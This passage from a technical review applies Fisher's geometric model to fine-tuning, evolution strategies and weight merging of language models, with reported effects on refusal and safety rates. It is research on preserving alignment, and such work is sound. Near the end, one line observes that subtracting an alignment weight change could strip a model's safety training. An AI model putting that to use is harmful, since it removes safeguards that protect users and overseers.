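Ba and colleagues dispute that large movements necessarily cause forgetting. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested five other abilities. Evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet average accuracy on the other tests changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 percentage points. With evolution strategies, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose on average for all three models, whereas it fell with GRPO. Ba and colleagues suggest that the model of Abdi and colleagues overfitted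 its small training set. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different training tasks and different tests of other abilities, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) offer a third account in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. Their laboratory's summary, *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies*, describes the losses on earlier tasks as drift, because performance on those tasks often recovers during training. It adds that reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. In Fisher's model, drift in many dimensions almost never reverses, so frequent recoveries would suggest that each earlier task depends on only a few dimensions.

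Their remedy, anchored weight decay, pulls the weights back towards their original values at every update. If each pull removes a fraction αλ of the displacement, drift in flat directions levels off at about the distance an unanchored model reaches after 1/(2αλ) updates. With α = 0.00075 and λ = 10, that is about 67 updates. The pull also opposes useful changes, so λ has to be small enough for the model to learn the task.

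### Effects on safety

No published study appears to have measured the safety of an aligned model after training it with evolution strategies on an unrelated task, so the prediction that such training erodes alignment is untested.

In the closest experiment, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) selected for safety itself. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the harmless ones. They then tested it on 200 other harmful requests and 200 mathematics problems.

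| Model | Unsafe responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with anchoring | 9.9% | 92.5% |

Mathematics is the unselected trait here, and its losses of three problems and one problem out of 200 are too small to mean much. The improvement in safety without anchoring could also be chance. The anchored model was clearly safer than the unanchored one. The one-trait calculation doesn't explain this difference, because anchoring should mainly protect unselected traits. Perhaps 30 requests measure safety so narrowly that drift can damage refusals of other requests. Latif and colleagues trained each version only once, so the difference may also come partly from the random numbers they used.

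Liu and colleagues also made safety the objective. After ordinary alignment training, they added a few steps that compare the loss at two opposite random perturbations of the weights and move the weights towards the one with the lower loss. This made the model's safety more robust to noise, so training with random changes doesn't inherently harm alignment.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports safety losses from selecting only for ability. Three models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at the start but only about 70% to 75% after 500 steps, with most of the loss in the first 200. Despite the word "evolution" in the title, both training methods were forms of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its own output. Their updates follow gradients, so the losses could come from updates in a harmful direction rather than from random drift.

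Chen and colleagues' noise measurements allow a rough forecast of when evolution strategies would weaken a model's refusals. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 stayed safe until the noise reached about 0.003 per weight. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the typical change per weight was 0.0027 after 400 updates, and by their formula it would reach 0.003 after about 480. If Qwen3 has a similar safety basin and the drift acts like random noise, its refusals should remain intact for the first 400 updates and start to fail soon after 480. A much earlier failure would suggest that the small part of the movement directed at the task also damages safety.

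## Merging models

Averaging the weights of several fine-tunes cancels part of the change each made. Fisher's model predicts that the average will usually be closer to the optimum than a typical fine-tune, but that any harm the fine-tunes all share will remain.

### Averaging fine-tunes of one parent

Suppose that k fine-tunes of an aligned parent each move it a distance r in trait space, in independent random directions. If the displacements combine additively, their average has a typical length of r/√k. The merged model's expected squared distance from the optimum is therefore

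d² + r²/k

compared with d² + r² for each fine-tune. Applying the same k fine-tunes one after another would give d² + kr², so merging them does 1/k² as much expected harm.

The shorter displacement also makes improvement more likely. In 100 dimensions with d = 1, a random step of length 0.5 has a 0.6% chance of being an improvement. The average of 25 such steps is about 0.1 long and has a 31% chance. The merge is still slightly worse than the parent on average, because r²/k never reaches zero.

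Averaging does not shrink a displacement that all the fine-tunes share, such as movement in the harmful direction that benign fine-tunes seem to have in common. In the table, d = 1 and each fine-tune has an independent random displacement of 0.5. In the last column, each fine-tune also moves 0.1 directly away from the optimum.

| Fine-tunes averaged | Squared distance, random part only | Squared distance with shared harm |
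|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.335 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.235 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.21 |

The shared part is only a fifth as long as the random part, but it accounts for nearly half of the harm from a single fine-tune and almost all of the harm from a merge of ten. The shared part would be hard to notice because any two of these fine-tunes are nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of only about 0.04.

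Merging preserves shared benefits in the same way. If the shared change of 0.1 pointed towards the optimum, each fine-tune would have an expected squared distance from the optimum of 1.06, slightly worse than the parent's, but a merge of five would have 0.86.

Researchers could measure the shared harm by fine-tuning one parent on many unrelated datasets, averaging k of the resulting models for different values of k, and plotting the damage against 1/k. In Fisher's model the points form a straight line, and its height at 1/k = 0 is the damage from the shared part of the changes alone.

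### When an average is no worse than its parents

The displacements don't have to be random for averaging to help. If two models are at distances d₁ and d₂ from the optimum and a distance D from each other, the squared distance of their midpoint from the optimum is exactly

(d₁² + d₂²)/2 − D²/4

The midpoint is therefore never worse than the parents' mean, and it gets better as the parents get farther apart. The guarantee about the mean also holds for any convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere like a bowl.

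Despite this guarantee, the midpoint can be farther from the optimum than the better parent. Suppose one model is 0.2 from the optimum, another is 1 from it, and the lines from the optimum to them are at right angles. Their midpoint has a squared distance of 0.26, half the parents' mean of 0.52, but it is about two and a half times as far from the optimum as the better parent. The midpoint is closer to the optimum than both parents only if D², the squared distance between the parents, is more than twice the difference between their squared distances from the optimum.

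Averaging models can fail when they are in separate regions of low loss. With a loss of (z² − 1)², models at z = −1 and z = 1 both have zero loss, but their average at z = 0 has a loss of 1. Networks trained from different random starts can be separated in this way because their internal units perform the same functions in a different order. Fisher's model has a single peak, so it cannot represent this. Models fine-tuned from one base model are less likely to have the problem because they start from the same weights.

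The guarantee also fails for methods that add changes instead of averaging them. Task arithmetic, for example, subtracts the parent's weights from each fine-tune's and adds the differences. If the displacements are random and independent, the expected harm is the same as from applying the fine-tunes in sequence.

People add the differences because averaging dilutes skills. Suppose that a parent falls short by 1 on each of three skills, and each of three specialists fully corrects one of them while drifting randomly by s in other traits. A specialist's expected squared shortfall is 2 + s². Averaging the three corrects a third of each shortfall and gives 1.33 + 0.33s², while adding their differences corrects all three fully and gives 3s². Adding is better than averaging only if s is below about 0.71.

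Extrapolation, which moves a model further in the direction that training moved it, has a similar risk. If a step of 0.5 brings a model from a distance of 1 from the optimum to 0.9, doubling the step takes it to about 1.06, farther than where it started. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* examined both interpolation and extrapolation for fitting human preferences, using models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Merging sometimes made parts of the text degenerate even when overall performance seemed to improve.

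### Hybrids in Fisher's model

Biologists use the same geometry to predict the fitness of hybrids. *Coadapted genomes and selection on hybrids* (Simon, Bierne and Welch, 2018) models two populations of organisms with two copies of each gene. The populations differ by many mutations, each with additive effects on the traits. A first-generation hybrid has one copy from each parent at every site where the populations differ, so its traits are midway between its parents' traits. This hybrid corresponds to a merge that averages weights.

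Later generations shuffle the genes, so a hybrid has two copies from one population at some sites and two copies from the other population at other sites. These hybrids resemble models merged by methods that take some weight changes from one model and some from another.

Simon and colleagues gave each hybrid a breakdown score proportional to its expected squared distance from the optimum. A score of 1 is the worst that hybrids between two perfectly adapted populations can expect. If h is the share of genes from the second population and p is the share of differing sites with one copy from each, the score is 4h(1 − h) − p when both populations are at the optimum. It is 2 − p when both have drifted away from it at random. For hybrids with half their genes from each population, this gives:

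| Parents | Parents' score | First generation | Second generation | Fully shuffled, no mixed sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both drifted at random | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both at the optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first row includes the averaging result as the case k = 2, where the squared distance halves. The second row shows a risk that averaging avoids. Two populations can reach the same optimum through different mutations that compensate for one another, but a hybrid that inherits a random half of those mutations loses that compensation. If two optimal parents differ by 100 mutations of length 0.1, a fully shuffled hybrid is typically 0.5 from the optimum.

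Schneemann and colleagues extended this to parents in any position. Shuffling helps on balance if the parents are farther apart than a random walk with the same mutations would take them, which happens when most of the mutations point the same way. It is harmful if they are closer together than that. Hybrids do best when the optimum lies exactly midway between the parents.

Simon and colleagues compared these predictions with new data from mussels and published data from maize, poplars, ragworts, mice, crickets and fruit flies, and found that the predictions generally held. Other models attribute hybrid failure to specific genes that don't work together. According to a review by Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch (2024), *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation*, Fisher's model differs from these in some of its predictions, including how incompatibilities build up as populations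 diverge.

### Specialists and conflicting conventions

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the genetics of sexual reproduction to model merging. Its experiments measured task accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment.

Gilestro compares averaging to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory that blending would halve a rare advantage at every cross until it disappeared. Gilestro shows that something similar happens when a new model learns from the average output of N parents. A rare skill is N times as likely to appear in at least one parent, but N times weaker in the average, so having more parents doesn't make it more likely to survive. This result applies to averaging weights only by analogy, because a network's output is not a linear function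 of its weights.

A model merged from specialists can still outperform all of them. Gilestro trained low-rank fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, then merged them. The merged model scored 65% overall, compared with 59% for the best specialist, at 0.5 billion parameters, and 87% compared with 81% at 7 billion. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. This fits the earlier calculation with three skills, in which averaging reduces the largest shortfall.

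On harder tasks, the advantage disappeared. Averaging the 7-billion-parameter specialists produced a model that scored 41%, the same as the best specialist, while sending each question to the appropriate specialist scored 50%. Gilestro concludes that dilution matters most when the specialists have learned to do much that the original model could not.

A larger distance between parents did not make merges fail. In one experiment, Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each classifier scored about 50% alone because it had forgotten the other's classes, but the network made by averaging the two scored 95.5%. When the networks learned contradictory labels for the same images, the averaged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3% as the share of contradictory classes rose.

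Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro taught pairs of specialist models opposite responses to ambiguous requests, such as sorting a list without specifying the order. When the responses fully conflicted, the merged models scored 2%, 12% and 16% in three runs, while their parents scored 23% to 25%. Longer training on unrelated tasks improved the merges. In Fisher's terms, each convention has its own optimum, and the average of two models can fall in the low-fitness region between them.

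Gilestro also tried to predict the losses for 39 pairs of specialists before merging them. The share of test questions on which the parents disagreed had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the loss. The cosine between their weight changes had a correlation of only 0.03, down from 0.60 before Gilestro added pairs that shared training data without conflicting. A developer could try the same check for safety by giving both parents borderline requests and counting how often only one refuses.

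Some merges fail for reasons other than conflict. In another experiment, three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model each learned a new skill in each of six generations. Accuracy fell from 65% to 27% when every lineage merged with another in every generation, but reached about 80% without merging. The collapse happened at the same point whether the conflicting skills were introduced earlier or later. When each lineage merged instead with its own ancestor from three generations earlier, final accuracy was 66%.

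### Safety after merging

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). Under Fisher's model, the damage should shrink quickly as the number of aligned parents grows. If one parent is a distance of 1 from the optimum and the others are at it, the average has a squared distance of 0.25 with two parents and 0.04 with five. But attack success rates can change abruptly, so even a small displacement could matter near the edge of a safety basin.

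Merging seems to do little harm when every parent is safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five fine-tunes of Llama 2 in all ten pairs, and the attack success rate on plain AdvBench requests stayed near zero. These rates are too low to show whether the merges were safer than their parents.

Choudhary and colleagues merged two fine-tunes of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, each trained for a different safety skill. One graded medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other refused jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get around safety training. They weighted the two models equally and tried four standard merging methods. Linear merging takes a plain average of the parameters, and SLERP averages them along an arc. TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether each remaining change should increase or decrease a parameter.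 DARE-TIES first drops some changes at random.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

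All four merged models scored between their parents on refusals, and much closer to the safer parent. Their grading accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing among four grades, while their parents averaged 38.9%. Measuring only refusals would miss this loss.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to the difference in size between the two weight changes. The changes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal change was four to five times as long as the other in each layer. To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal model on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000. The linear merge then refused 58.8% of jailbreaks but still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

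Conflicting conventions may be part of the reason. One parent had learned to answer a harmful request with a grade and the other with a refusal, and a single response can't easily be both. The tiny cosine would not reveal such a conflict, just as the cosine between weight changes did not predict failed merges in Gilestro's experiments.

### Merging with the aligned parent

Merging a fine-tune with its aligned parent shortens its displacement from the parent, including any harmful part it shares with other fine-tunes. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested such merges as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA), then measured how often Llama Guard 3 judged the models' answers to harmful requests unsafe.

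| Model and task | Unsafe: parent | Unsafe: fine-tune | Unsafe: merge | Accuracy: parent | Accuracy: fine-tune | Accuracy: merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, mathematics | 5.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 22.7% | 27.4% | 25.9% |
| Llama 2, biomedical | 5.0% | 12.5% | 8.1% | 55.2% | 72.6% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1, biomedical | 11.3% | 23.5% | 14.2% | 74.4% | 78.8% | 77.4% |
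| Qwen2, mathematics | 18.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 58.4% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2, biomedical | 18.2% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 54.6% | 77.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5, biomedical | 14.2% | 20.2% | 14.9% | 73.2% | 78.8% | 77.6% |

On safety, the merge fell between the parent and the fine-tune in six cases and was less than one percentage point safer than both in the two Qwen2 cases. On average, merging removed 83% of the increase in unsafe answers and kept 71% of the gain in accuracy. These shares would add up to 100% if both measures changed linearly between the two models. They add up to more in all eight cases, as expected if both losses are convex. If the parent were optimal for safety, the fine-tune optimal for the task, and both losses quadratic, a merge halfway between them would achieve 75% on each. A threshold for refusals could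 produce a similar pattern for safety.

Djuhera and colleagues' own method takes only the layers whose changes point away from the alignment direction and merges them with a separate fine-tune trained on safe answers. It reduced unsafe answers to between 7.5% and 11.1%, below the original level for every model except Llama 2, with almost no loss of task accuracy. Llama 3.1's mathematics accuracy was 78.5% when they selected layers by the direction of the change, but only 42.1% when they selected them by its size. They found plain averaging more reliable than TIES, which worked for Llama 2 on mathematics but failed on the biomedical task and for the other three models.

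Another of their baselines, which subtracts the weight change of a deliberately unsafe model from the fine-tune, was less successful. For Qwen2.5 on mathematics, it left 18.3% of answers unsafe and reduced accuracy to 56.3%, barely above the original model's. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more generally that subtracting too much often damages fluency and task performance, while subtracting too little may leave the unsafe behaviour in place. Someone could also subtract the alignment change itself to remove a model's safety training.

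Adding an alignment change can restore safety almost completely. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) started from a medical version of Llama 3 and added the difference between Meta's aligned model and its unaligned base. The merged model gave safe answers to 99.7% of 3,021 test prompts, about the same as the aligned parent, with little loss of medical accuracy. Further alignment training of the medical model achieved 81.5% with low-rank updates and 89.6% with full updates. SLERP, which averages the models, was about 10% less safe than adding the differences. Additivity predicts this, because averaging dilutes the alignment change that adding preserves.

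The method also worked for finance and programming, but it made a mathematics model both less safe and worse at mathematics. In that case, the effects of the two changes were not additive. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

Averaging an aligned model with its unaligned base has the opposite effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base models' level of about 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

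The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. This would follow if safety scores were convex, but they need not be, and Choudhary and colleagues' merges show that an ability can fall well below the parents' mean. A partly aligned model may also follow instructions better than its base, so it could do more harm with the same share of unsafe answers.
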